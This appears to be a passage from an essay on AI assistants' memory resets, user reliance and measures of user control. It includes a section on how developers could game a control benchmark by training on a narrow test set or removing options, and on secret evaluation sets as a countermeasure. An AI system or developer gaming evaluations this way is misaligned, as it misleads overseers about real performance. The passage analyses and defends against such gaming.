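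Users keep their habits even when a company erases an assistant's memory. People in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that had no memory of earlier sessions. If reliance grows the same way, resetting the assistant would have much less effect than the model implies.

Resets also have drawbacks, as Oberman acknowledges. Someone who uses an assistant to manage a chronic illness would have to explain their history, medication and preferences every time, and might get worse advice if they left something out. They would also lose some control, because their earlier instructions would no longer apply. A better compromise might be to let users keep a list of facts and standing instructions that they can read and edit, while the assistant forgets how they responded to praise or persuasion. That would preserve the most useful kind of continuity, but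 researchers would still need to test whether it reduces reliance.

### Gaming a measure of control

Any measure of control can become less accurate once a company optimizes for it, an example of Goodhart's law. Suppose users give 10,000 kinds of instruction and a company's test covers 200 of them. If the company trains on the test, responsiveness might rise from 0.80 to 0.98 for those 200 while falling to 0.70 for the rest. The company would report a large improvement, but average responsiveness across all 10,000 would have fallen from 0.80 to about 0.71. The company could also raise its score without training, by removing options that the assistant handles badly.

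Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using their measure to monitor a system but not to train it, and Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating their benchmark as a score to maximize. Keeping a measure out of the training reward isn't enough if the developer still uses it to choose between versions. Outside evaluators could make it harder to optimize for the measure by drawing new test instructions from recent use and keeping them secret until after a release. If an assistant did well on the published tests but much worse on the secret ones, its developer had probably been training it to pass the published tests.
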